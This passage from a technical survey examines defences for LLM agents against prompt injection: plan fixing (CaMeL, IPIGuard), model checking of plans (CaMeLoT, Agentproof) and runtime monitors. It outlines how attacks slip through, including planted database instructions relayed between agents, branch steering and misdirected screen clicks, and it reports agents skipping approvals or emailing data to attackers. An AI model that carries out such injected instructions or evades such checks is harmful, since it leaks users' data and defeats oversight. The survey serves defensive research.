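Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with and without its policies. They divided the 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would not contain, so fixing the plan should be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contains everything the attack needs.

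| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without attack | Resisted, attack outside the plan | Resisted, attack possible within the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 66.7% | 98 of 99 | 141 of 141 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 70.8% | 240 of 241 | 138 of 141 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 37.5% | 97 of 97 | 134 of 134 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 37.5% | 216 of 216 | 141 of 141 |

The policies reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. There were only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are above 20 percentage points, but other tests had similar results. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a similar system called TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 with its policies off and 8 with them on, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

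The policies stopped very few attacks in these runs. With policies off, only five attacks succeeded, because the quarantined model nearly always returned the right value. This is weak evidence for leaving policies off, because AgentDojo uses standard attacks, and the fixed plan would not protect a user from an attacker who had found wording that makes the quarantined model return the wrong value.

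Both successes outside the plan involved a user who asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a case for every tool, so that the program could carry out whatever the file contained. The agent never left this plan, which was fixed in advance, but the plan permitted almost anything, much like a very coarse control-flow graph.

The labels can also fail to track untrusted data. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer text made CaMeL treat the result as trusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) says that labels that follow only copied data also miss implicit flows, which CaMeL's strict mode is designed to catch.

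### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, an assumption that fails when the "user" is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator delegated work to a database agent and a notification agent. All three ran CaMeL without policies. The researchers asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

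The first two agents followed the same plans as they would have without the attack. The orchestrator then asked the notification agent to send the summary to Julie, and included the summary in the request. The notification agent treated the whole request as trusted input, including the planted instruction. Its privileged model wrote a plan with an extra line that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

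The paper proves that this problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data and agents can pass tool results to one another in their requests. In every such hierarchy, some user instruction will let untrusted data shape an agent's plan, even though every agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

The fix gives each request two channels. One carries a message that the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and the other carries values from tools, which stay hidden from that model. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, averaged over five models. With CaMeL on each agent separately, 0.2% succeeded, and all of those crossed from one agent to another. With the two channels, no attack succeeded in 949 cases per model.

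### Filling in a graph of tool calls

*IPIGuard*, by An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), fixes the plan as a graph instead of a program. Each node is a tool call, and an edge means that the second call needs the first one's result. The planning model marks as unknown any argument it cannot determine yet. During the task, a model goes through the graph in order and fills in the missing arguments from earlier results.

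The graph fixes which tools are called and in what order, but not the values that the plan left open. In the contract plan, the recipient would be an unknown argument, and the model would be reading the attacker's message when it filled it in. IPIGuard has no labels to check afterwards, and relies instead on a technique that An and colleagues call fake tool invocation. The harness prompts the model to turn any instruction it finds in the results into a separate tool call. It then pretends to have carried out that call, so that the model can return to the user's task and fill in the intended argument. This often works, but it depends on how the model responds to a prompt, so it does not provide the kind of guarantee that the graph does.

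IPIGuard is more flexible than a fixed program in one respect. During the task, the model may add calls that only read information, while calls that change something remain limited to the plan. In tests with GPT-4o-mini and one type of attack on AgentDojo, An and colleagues measured what each mechanism contributed:

| Added reading calls | Fake invocation | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
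|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 52.6% | 3.2% |
| yes | no | 65.0% | 4.8% |
| no | yes | 51.6% | 0.3% |
| yes | yes | 69.1% | 0.6% |

Fixing the set of tools completely therefore lowered this agent's score by 12 to 18 percentage points. Across four types of attack, the full system reduced the attacks' average success rate from 13.16% to 0.69%. In a separate comparison without attacks, it completed 67.01% of tasks, against 68.04% for an undefended agent. It used more than twice as many tokens and took about twice as long.

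Added reading calls can leak private data, although An and colleagues consider them safe because they carry out no concrete action. Willison pointed out in 2023 that an agent that can request any web address can send private data to an attacker's server by putting it in the address. Some of the successful attacks in the tests were visits to a website the attacker had named, which the researchers dismissed as having no real-world impact. A safer rule would also restrict where a reading call can send its request.

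### Tying permission to one exact action

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, by Santos-Grueiro (2026), does without a fixed plan. The model may read untrusted text and propose any action it likes. A gate just before execution then checks three things separately:

- **The fields.** Text that an attacker could have written cannot choose the tool, the recipient or the approval status. Trusted code can validate a particular value, such as a file path, and release it for one field only. The same path cannot then serve as a command.
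- **The effect.** Some arguments are programs in their own right, such as a patch or a database query. The gate authorises the exact change that the patch would make to a particular version of the repository, so the same patch cannot run against another version.
- **The invocation.** The call itself needs permission to happen at this point. An error log cannot trigger a second write to a production database by claiming that the first one failed.

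The gate ties all three to one record of the proposed action, called a manifest. It then uses up a permission valid only for that manifest. Any later change to the action alters the manifest, so the gate blocks the changed action.

For the contract plan, trusted code would have to validate Bob's address, perhaps against the company directory, before the address could go in the recipient field. The summary could go into the body as plain data. A hidden instruction to send the email twice would fail because there is no permission for a second send. These checks cover who influenced an action but not who may read its contents, so a secret price in the summary could still reach Bob.

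Santos-Grueiro tested the gate in 400 coding episodes. The agent completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 episodes its output was malformed, in 61 the gate had no authorisation for the effect, and in 35 the action ran but did not solve the task. On AgentDojo, 199 of 720 episodes ended in safe completion, but that total combines six defence settings, so it is not the gate's completion rate. No unauthorised field, effect or invocation got through in either test.

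In one adversarial test, models proposed an unauthorised field in 196 of 300 cases, so the gate did have something to stop. But "unauthorised" means contrary to the policy, so a mistake in the policy would not count as a failure. Such mistakes are easy to make. An audit of the policies for 24 kinds of action found 18 problems in the first version, nine of them serious, including approvals written in ordinary language and arguments that had effects but weren't classified as having them. Santos-Grueiro corrected these problems, but other developers would have to find the ones in their own policies.

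### Agents that must read before they can plan

The comparison with compiled programs is weakest in how the graph is produced. A compiled program exists in full before it runs, and Abadi and colleagues over-approximate its jumps, so their graph should include every path the program legitimately takes. Enforcing the graph slows the program but should not stop it from working. An agent's plan is a model's prediction of what a task will require. If it omits a necessary step, enforcement blocks useful work.

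Some tasks cannot be planned in any detail until the agent has read something, as when a user asks it to do whatever is on a to-do list. If the agent writes a new plan after reading the list, text that an attacker put there may influence the plan. Abadi and colleagues had a similar difficulty with programs that generate code as they run, which do not fit easily with the assumption that code cannot change. They regarded this as a minor problem because most software was fairly static, but much of the appeal of agents is that they adapt to new information.

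Most of the benchmark results above understate the problem. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and in which some of the instructions the agent encounters are helpful, such as a notice on a checkout page asking it to log in first. The following table gives the share of these tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them:

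| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% | 3.3% | 11.7% |

CaMeL also let no attacks through, but it completed no tasks, which left attackers little opportunity. Progent, whose permissions can change during a task, and DRIFT, which combines an initial plan with validation during the task, kept some of their usefulness. CaMeL may still be useful in practice, since Li and colleagues chose only tasks of the kind it handles worst, but the zeros show that its AgentDojo results are weak evidence of how it performs on open-ended work.

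The loss is smaller on ordinary professional tasks and with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, each carried out by several agents together. It lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In some, an agent could not find data for the requested date or machine and returned data for a similar one, and the calling agent's plan had no step to catch the substitution. The researchers also had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes code to process results that it never reads.

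### Recovering the lost tasks

One reply is to plan for more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost any click can lead to an unexpected window. The privileged model writes branches in advance for what might appear. The plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

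Each branch gives the agent another way to adapt, but it may also give an attacker another choice to influence. In about 24 of the 40 branches, the program's path depends on the answer of a model that may be processing untrusted content. Peters-Gill and colleagues call an attacker's influence over these choices branch steering. It does not violate control-flow integrity, because the attacker can choose only among paths already in the plan. However, this restriction offers less protection as the number of paths grows.

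Screens also make data-only deviations harder to catch. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack on this design in which the agent's task is to upvote a forum post. Under the plan, the agent gets the button's position from a vision model and clicks there. Text on the page is meant to make the vision model return the position of a different button, one that downvotes another post. The plan doesn't change, and a click has no named recipient or amount that a policy could check.

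Another approach lets the plan make exceptions. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose plan can endorse a particular untrusted value, meaning declare it acceptable for a sensitive action. The model decides on endorsements while writing the plan, before it reads anything untrusted. It first tests its code on simulated tools that return harmless results, so it can fix errors without reading anything from an attacker.

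With its label checks always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies. Without endorsement, completion with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%. But endorsement also creates a risk, because an endorsed value passes the check no matter who wrote it. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in a task where the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

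*Twin Agent* (2026) reports a better trade-off from separating privileges and giving the agent a compressed version of its context. Attacks almost never succeeded, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than an undefended one.

Developers can also accept the loss and build narrower agents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper that Willison (2025) discusses, recommends designs that prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. An agent that only pays invoices or answers questions about orders can follow a plan that its developers wrote and tested before any user's request arrived. Its graph then comes from people who know the whole task, much as a compiled program's graph comes from the finished program.

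## Checking a whole plan before it runs

Control-flow integrity keeps an agent to its plan, but the plan may be bad. It might disconnect a computer from the network without approval, or open a ticket and never close it. These faults involve the order of steps or a missing step, so checking one call at a time can miss them. Model checking covers every path through a plan before the agent starts. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample.

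### States, paths and temporal operators

A model checker works on a finite set of states and the transitions between them. For a plan written as code, a state records which line comes next and a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has already requested approval. An ordinary line gives one transition, to the line after it, and a condition gives two, one for each branch.

The rules are written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Nikolaou and colleagues use computation tree logic (CTL), which Clarke and Emerson introduced in 1981. Several of their examples come from a security operations centre, where an agent investigates alerts and may isolate a computer that seems to be compromised:

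| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **G** (always) | true in every state along a path | whenever the agent isolates a computer, it has already requested approval |
| **F** (eventually) | true in some state along a path | the agent resolves the ticket |
| **U** (until) | one thing stays true until another becomes true | the agent isolates nothing until it has confirmed which computer is affected |
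| **A** (on all paths) | whichever branches the plan takes | with **F**, every possible run finishes |

A rule combines these symbols. The approval rule is **AG**(isolate ⇒ approval_requested), where ⇒ means "implies". The rule that every ticket must be closed is **AG**(open_ticket ⇒ **AF**(resolve ∨ escalate)), where ∨ means "or". CTL also has **E**, which means "on at least one path".

To test an "always" rule, the checker starts at the first state, follows every transition and records each state it reaches. The search ends because there are finitely many states. If none of them breaks the rule, the plan passes. For an "eventually" rule, the checker looks for a path that ends or loops forever without the promised step. A monitor can't do this because it has only the steps taken so far.

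If a loop can always repeat once more, one possible path repeats it forever, and any check that a later step will eventually run fails. Model checkers therefore usually let the user exclude such paths with a fairness assumption.

### How CaMeLoT models a plan

CaMeLoT adds a model checker between CaMeL's planning model and the interpreter that runs the plan. The planning model writes in a restricted form of Python without arbitrary `while` loops, which makes the plan's structure easy to extract. CaMeLoT divides the code into tool calls, plain assignments, conditions and loops. It uses each tool's signature to identify the arguments, so a rule about a message's recipient applies however the model wrote the call.

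Every variable gets a rank that reflects its origin:

trusted < user < untrusted < qllm.

Text in the plan itself is trusted. Parameters from the user's query are trusted less, the output of outside tools less still, and the output of the quarantined model, "qllm", least of all. A value computed from several others is trusted only as much as the least trusted of them. CaMeLoT marks a value as tainted when its trust level depends on facts that aren't yet known, such as whether the description of a calendar event came from the user or a stranger.

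CaMeLoT ignores the tests in `if` statements as well as those in loops, so the checker treats every branch as possible. Suppose a plan requests approval if an alert is severe and later, under a second `if` with the same test, isolates the computer. Either both steps run or neither does, but the model includes a path that skips the request and still isolates the computer, so the checker rejects a safe plan.

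CaMeLoT passes the model and the relevant rules to nuXmv, an existing model checker. If every rule holds, CaMeL runs the plan with its usual runtime checks.

### A message to an address from untrusted text

The worked example in the paper is a plan with three calls, here slightly shortened:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email    = ask_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
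send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The rule is that the recipient of a direct message must be trusted:

**AG**(send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted).

The plan has no branches, so its model is a single path through five states:

| State | Call | What the model records |
|---|---|---|
| start | none | nothing yet |
| 1 | `read_channel_messages` | `messages` is untrusted |
| 2 | `ask_model` | `email` has rank qllm |
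| 3 | `send_direct_message` | the recipient is `email`, so it is tainted |
| end | none | the plan has finished |

State 3 breaks the rule, and nuXmv returns the path that leads there. CaMeLoT then generates a prompt that names the broken rule, describes the path and gives general advice on repairs. The planning model writes a new plan, and the cycle repeats until a plan passes or the allowed number of attempts runs out.

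This plan is hard to repair. Any plan that takes Bob's address from the messages will have a tainted recipient. The planning model could look Bob up in a company directory, if the rules count that tool's output as trusted. It could also make up a plausible address and write it into the plan. That plan would pass, because all text in the plan counts as trusted, whether the user typed it or the model guessed it.

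### Repairing plans from counterexamples

Repair of this kind is rare in agent security. Dantas and colleagues found that all but one of the enforcement systems they reviewed respond to a violation by blocking the action, logging it or aborting the task. The exception, Agent-C, replaces only the offending call with a permitted alternative.

Nikolaou and colleagues do not measure how often CaMeLoT's repairs succeed. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a related problem, coordination between several agents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote protocols that specified which agent could send which messages and when each agent could lock a shared resource. A model checker then tried every order in which the agents might act, within set limits, and returned any failure to Claude. Of 48 protocols, 30 passed at the first attempt and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Protocols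 for 14 of the 16 easy tasks passed at the first attempt, compared with 4 of the 16 hard ones.

Most of the failures were deadlocks, in which agents wait for one another forever. In a separate test on 15 tasks, runs with verified protocols ended in deadlock or endless repetition 14.1% of the time, compared with 31.1% for unverified ones. Some verified runs still failed because the agents received the protocol in their prompts and could take its steps in the wrong order. CaMeLoT avoids this problem because the interpreter runs the same code that the checker approved.

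A repair can also pass the check by removing the difficult part of a task. When the checker ran out of time, the model sometimes simplified a protocol's retries and branches, which Xia and colleagues found could drop behaviour the task needed. Similarly, a plan that sends nothing satisfies every security rule about sending, so the checker also needs rules about what the plan must achieve.

### CaMeLoT's experiments

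In the first of three experiments, Nikolaou and colleagues rewrote CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo in CTL. They could state 22 of 28 in full. The other six depended at least partly on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file. They then ran both systems on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model and no attacks. In 22 tasks, both systems allowed a plan that failed to do what the user wanted. The other 75 divided as follows:

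| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both passed | 42 |
| Both blocked | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT passed | 9 |
| Only CaMeL passed | 7 |

CaMeL and CaMeLoT disagreed on 16 tasks, mostly because CaMeL blocked plans based on runtime facts. Six of the seven tasks that only CaMeL passed were office tasks. CaMeLoT could only partly reproduce CaMeL's trust labels for 13 of the 14 office tools in the comparison, so its cautious labeling is a likely cause. The 17 tasks that both systems blocked should worry users more, because they were ordinary requests with no attack involved. CaMeLoT might have recovered some of them with full repair switched on, but in this comparison it could only rewrite unsupported code.

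The second experiment used seven rules for a security-operations agent, one safe plan, and seven variants that each broke one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven variants, while a simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only taint caught one. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen rules that CaMeL's per-call policies cannot naturally express.

A monitor that remembers earlier calls would have been a stronger baseline. Five of the variants contain a definite wrong step, such as isolating a computer before confirming that it is the right one, and the monitor could stop each one there. The static check's only advantage on these five is that it acts earlier. Catching the other two requires knowledge of the whole plan, because one never isolates the computer and the other opens a ticket that it never resolves or escalates.

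One of the seven rules is also too strict for general use. The rule **AF**(isolate) requires every path to isolate the computer, so it would reject a plan that isolates it only if the alert turns out to be genuine.

In a follow-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans itself from requests designed to produce bad ones. In one request, the user claimed to be short of time and told the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT caught the bad plan in all four tests, and the simplified CaMeL caught none.

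The third experiment dealt with what the plan must achieve. A language model read the user's request and proposed rules by filling in fixed forms, such as "*b* only after *a*". Ordinary code rejected any proposal that named an unknown tool and turned the rest into CTL. For example, one user asked the agent to check recent transactions and to change the password if anything looked suspicious. The resulting rule was

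**AG**(get_transactions ⇒ **EF**(update_password)).

After the check, at least one path must still lead to the password change. **AF** would be wrong here, because it would require the change even if nothing was suspicious.

The model identified exactly the required actions in 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, and in three more once the researchers allowed for conditional steps. In 20 further cases with handwritten plans, the extracted rules accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one. Whether such rules capture what the user wants is a separate problem. The fixed forms matter most for weak models. When GPT-4.1 nano wrote CTL directly, all its formulas were usable in only 12 of the 97 tasks, compared with 96 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

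### One automaton for the graph and the log

Xavier and colleagues' tool, Agentproof, applies a similar search to workflow graphs that developers build. It first looks for structural faults. In their example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority email and forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent messages still go out, but normal ones silently stop. Someone watching the agent would notice nothing until a normal message arrived, whereas Agentproof reports the dead end and the path to it before deployment.

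Agentproof compiles each rule about order into an automaton like those Schneider used for monitors. The automaton for the earlier rule against sending email after reading a secret file has two states, Clean and Exposed. A workflow might have one branch that reads the file and another that does not, with both leading to the same sending step. Agentproof follows the workflow graph and the automaton together, so it reaches that step once in Clean, which is harmless, and once in Exposed, which is a violation.

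The same automaton can then follow the log of a live run, taking one step per event. This works even if the framework changes the graph during the run. In the evaluation, the search found a missing human review after an email draft, an error that ten random runs of the workflow had not revealed. The structural checks were also fast, running in about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

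Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows that they had written themselves. Five (27%) had structural defects, and ten (55%) broke a rule requiring human approval. The researchers had included faults on purpose, so these percentages do not indicate how common such faults are in practice. For real systems, *FAOPs* (2026) cites an audit that found 94.1% of 835 agent configurations on GitHub to be structurally incomplete, but that audit used a different formal system.

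The 55% is also less alarming than it sounds. In this test, Agentproof checked only whether a workflow contained a human step anywhere. The published precision figure implies that three of the ten cases were clear violations, one was a false alarm and six were debatable. For LangGraph workflows, Agentproof counts any step with "human" in its name as a human step, so it would count a model call named `human_review`.

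Agentproof's version of "eventually" is much weaker than CaMeLoT's. The automaton for the rule `deploy -> F approve`, which appears to require an approval after every deployment, reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before an approval. A workflow that deploys once and never gets approval therefore passes, though CaMeLoT's **AF** would reject it.

### Meijer's case for proof before action

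Meijer argues that an agent should not act until a checker has verified its plan, a pattern he summarises as "generate, verify, then execute". He says tests before deployment can reveal harmful behaviour but cannot show that there is none, and an audit of the logs comes after the damage. If users have to approve every call, they get tired and start clicking "Allow" without reading. He considers a monitor better, but it may still act too late to prevent all harm, as in the inbox example, and it can't guarantee that every path is safe. He says that with a proof, violations never begin, so there is nothing to roll back.

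In a later talk, *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) framed this as a question of who carries the burden of proof. Courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person harms society more than releasing a guilty one. For agents, he thinks allowing an unsafe action does more harm than refusing a safe one. Plans are also easy to produce, so if the checker can't prove that one is safe, the harness can throw it away and ask for another.

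In Meijer's scheme, a form of proof-carrying code, the AI model writes both the plan and the proof. His example is a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for one dollar. The dealer would write down a minimum price for each type of car. A solver would then search for any sale the plan allows below that minimum, and the plan would run only if no such sale existed.

Meijer acknowledges that somebody has to write these rules, and his 2025 example shows how easily they can go wrong. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the agent's plan deletes every text file in the folder. If the specification requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, the plan passes. The specification also needs a frame condition, which states that everything else stays as it was.

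Meijer noted in 2025 that nobody had formally measured whether planning in advance makes agents less effective. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compared fixed and changing plans for web agents on 158 hard tasks. Fixed plans gave more consistent results, while agents that revised their plans often got stuck in loops or marked subtasks as finished too early. This supports Meijer's view to some extent, but the study did not formally verify the plans, and agents with plans of any kind completed only 45 of the tasks at least once.

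### Plans that have to change

The best reply to Meijer is that many tasks cannot be planned in full before they begin. In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) argue that a plan fixed in advance has to cover everything that might happen, which makes it either too complex to analyse or so permissive that an attacker can do a lot while staying within it. Meijer's remedy of generating another plan doesn't help when the agent needs information it can get only by acting, as in the AgentDyn tasks, none of which CaMeL completed.

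*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports that plan-first systems have so far worked only with small sets of tools whose effects are known. A click on a web page comes with no description of its effects.

Kaer checks a plan before it runs and again after each revision. The system starts with a minimal plan for a team of agents. When a step fails, the agent responsible picks a reason from a fixed list. The planning model receives only that reason, because the agent's own words could contain planted instructions. The planning model can then revise the remaining steps using a fixed set of repair operations. Before the new plan runs, the system checks it against rules about which capabilities each step may use and which agents may receive the step's output.

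With the model gpt-5.6-sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks. ControlValve, a defence that sets its policy at the start, blocked 69.8%, and an undefended system blocked 35.0%. Without attacks, Kaer completed 64.3% of tasks and ControlValve completed 54.3%. Mallick and colleagues designed the benchmark themselves, around tasks that require replanning. Most of the successful attacks used false results from agents, which the plan check does not examine.

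The objection therefore rules out a single proof for a whole task, but developers can still check the plan for each stage before it runs. They lose one of the benefits Meijer described, because by the time a third plan fails its check, the agent has already carried out the first two. The checker also has to start from the current state of the task. Otherwise it might reject a revised plan for lacking an approval that the agent has already obtained.

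### Facts that the plan does not contain

Even an exhaustive search covers only what the plan contains. The plan lacks the answers to questions and concrete values such as Bob's address. The "safe" plan in CaMeLoT's second experiment requests approval and then isolates the computer without checking the reply. As in *ETAS*, the rule requires only the request, so the agent will isolate the computer even after a refusal unless the approval tool stops the plan.

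Access rights can change between the check and the action. For example, a colleague may share a file with an outsider after the checker has approved a plan to add confidential figures to it. CaMeLoT leaves such cases to CaMeL, which checks who can read the file at the time of the call.

The content of a model's answer is also unknown before the plan runs. In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) write down what must be true before each step of a workflow and what should be true after it. A proof checker then verifies that earlier steps establish what later ones need, on the explicit assumption that a language model given suitable input can produce the promised output. In tests on software bugs and questions about research papers, workflows that passed the check did 11.94% better on average than those that failed. The check therefore seems to pick out better workflows, but it cannot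 show that a summary of a contract will be accurate. Wang and colleagues test the assumption on an actual run by examining the results afterwards, sometimes with another language model as the judge.

Finally, CaMeLoT treats each tool as a black box, so its model omits the stray copy that `read_file` leaves behind. Meijer's approach has the same limit. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of another of his talks, includes a short program with a proof that it never requests a file deletion. According to the write-up, the proof would still hold if the interpreter secretly deleted files whenever the program asked to read one.

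### When a promised step never happens

CaMeLoT can prove that a plan resolves every ticket it opens, but a ticket may still stay open when the plan runs, because CaMeLoT's model of the plan assumes that each call leads to the next. The safe security-operations plan opens a ticket, requests approval, isolates the computer and resolves the ticket, in that order. If the computer is offline, the isolation command might fail, and the plan would stop before resolving the ticket. CaMeL's own runtime checks can also block a call, and then none of the later steps run, including those the static check relied on.

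How much this matters depends on how often steps fail and whether the agent can adapt. *AEROS* (2026) tested a robot-control system in which an alignment step failed 30% of the time. A fixed plan succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, while replanning after every step succeeded in all 100. Xia and colleagues had a similar result with their coordination protocols. When a strict controller managed every message and lock, 4.5% of runs ended in deadlock or endless repetition, but only 44.7% met all their objectives, because the controller could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. A looser monitor let agents work around such failures. Its deadlock rate was 8.8%, but 81.5% of its runs met every objective.

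A developer can add failure branches to the plan that escalate the ticket to a person after any error. The checker can then prove that every path either resolves the ticket or escalates it, provided the escalation tool itself works. Retrying a failed call until it succeeds does not remove this condition, because the call might fail forever. Xia and colleagues did not check for guarantees that every run finishes. A reviewing agent may have good reason to keep rejecting a draft, and requiring every run to finish would have excluded protocols that were working as intended.

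## Watching actions as they happen

A plan that passes every static check can still send the contract summary to the wrong Bob. A runtime monitor is meant to catch that mistake by checking the actual address just before the agent sends the email.

### One call, step by step

For the last line of the contract plan, a monitored call goes roughly like this:

1. The harness intercepts the call. The model has requested `send_email`, but the tool has not started.
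2. The harness parses the request into fields, such as the tool's name, the recipient and the body, so that a rule can test the recipient without searching through free text.
3. The monitor retrieves what it has kept from earlier calls, for instance that the agent has read a confidential file.
4. The monitor evaluates its rules against the call and this history.
5. It allows the call, blocks it, changes it or asks a person to decide.
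6. It records the call, the decision and the result.

Monitors that skip the third step miss harm that results from a series of individually permitted actions, as the tests with the calendar assistant's disclosure limit showed. *LEANGUARD* (2026) places formally verified rules in front of an agent's tools. The rules blocked 411 calls for coming at the wrong time, usually before the agent had authenticated the customer or read the relevant record. The same calls might have been acceptable a few actions later, so a monitor that kept no history could not have distinguished the mistimed calls from acceptable ones.

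### Anderson's three requirements

The idea of passing every access through one checkpoint comes from military computing. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the main danger as a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run programs to take control of the machine. An agent that has read a planted instruction poses a similar danger, because it has legitimate access and an attacker influences what it attempts.

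Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program refers to data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the reference against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that carries out these checks has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied them to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without this confinement, so the system did not always invoke the check. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken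 into it several times.

The report also warned against relying on such testers. Their failure to break in does not show that a system is secure, because other attackers might succeed. Likewise, a monitor that stops every attack in a benchmark might still miss others.

For agents, a short program that evaluates fixed rules can plausibly meet the first and third requirements if the agent cannot edit the rules. A language model used as the monitor cannot meet the third, because nobody can test it completely. The second is difficult for any monitor, because an agent can affect the outside world through many parts of a computer.

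### Gateway, harness or kernel

Developers can put a monitor in three main places: inside the harness itself, in the kernel (the core of the operating system), or in a gateway, a separate service through which the harness sends its requests to tool servers.

| Place | What the monitor can read | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | the full request, including the tool's name and arguments | anything that does not pass through the gateway |
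| Harness | the tool's name, its arguments and the session so far | anything that does not pass through the harness's checkpoint |
| Kernel | file paths, network addresses and running programs | the tool call, task and purpose behind an operation |

A gateway in front of the mail server could read the recipient and the whole summary, and apply a rule to either. A kernel monitor would record that some process had opened a connection to the mail server, which doesn't help decide whether this Bob should receive this contract. It would, however, record the stray copy that `read_file` leaves behind, as a write to a certain path. It would also record operations by programs unrelated to the agent, and someone has to install it on the machine where the agent runs.

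In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) analysed this trade-off between meaning and coverage. They listed 15 kinds of route by which an agent's action can take effect and compared eight monitor placements, from no monitor to one in the kernel. No placement or combination of placements above the kernel covers all 15. Adding a gateway to a monitor in the harness provides more information about each call but doesn't extend coverage. A kernel monitor could in principle cover nearly everything, but most of the products the researchers classified use placements with narrower coverage.

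They also tested the analysis on real products. Their software replayed a fixed set of actions while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. It then compared that record with the monitor's log. Before each run, the software attempted an action that the policy had to deny, to confirm that the monitor was working. The results matched the predictions, but the test actions used only four of the 15 kinds of route, so the findings about the other 11 come from analysing designs. The kernel product in the test checked fewer than half of the actions, because a kernel monitor covers only the operations for which it has hooks. An action counts as "checked" if the monitor received it, whether or not the monitor made the right decision.

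Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining a monitor in the harness with one in the kernel. For the contract plan, the kernel monitor could crudely limit which servers and folders the agent may use, while the harness monitor checks the recipient and the text.

### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing a monitor's rules. Their opening example has a Bob of its own. A user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, who is the user's son, and the agent might choose another Bob. The rule therefore requires confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. A similar rule for the contract plan would be:

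```
rule @check_recipient
trigger send_email
check
    !is_in_directory
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A rule takes effect only if all its conditions hold. Each condition is an ordinary function that can use the user's request and the run so far, so a developer can write rules that depend on history. A rule can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. AgentSpec is built on LangChain, a common framework for agents, and applies its rules before an action, after the result arrives, and when the agent declares the task finished.

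In a simulated household, a robot agent without rules completed dangerous tasks in nine of ten hazard categories, including 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With rules, it completed no dangerous tasks, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet, covered 96 dangerous scenarios.

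The results for code were less clear. The researchers gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. In 58 of the 89 others, the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction requested. Excluding those 58, the rules caught about 91% of the programs. Acting as the user, the researchers then approved 58 of the flagged programs as harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. Because the researchers had written the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, the tests show that the language can express such rules but provide little evidence about risks that a developer did not foresee.

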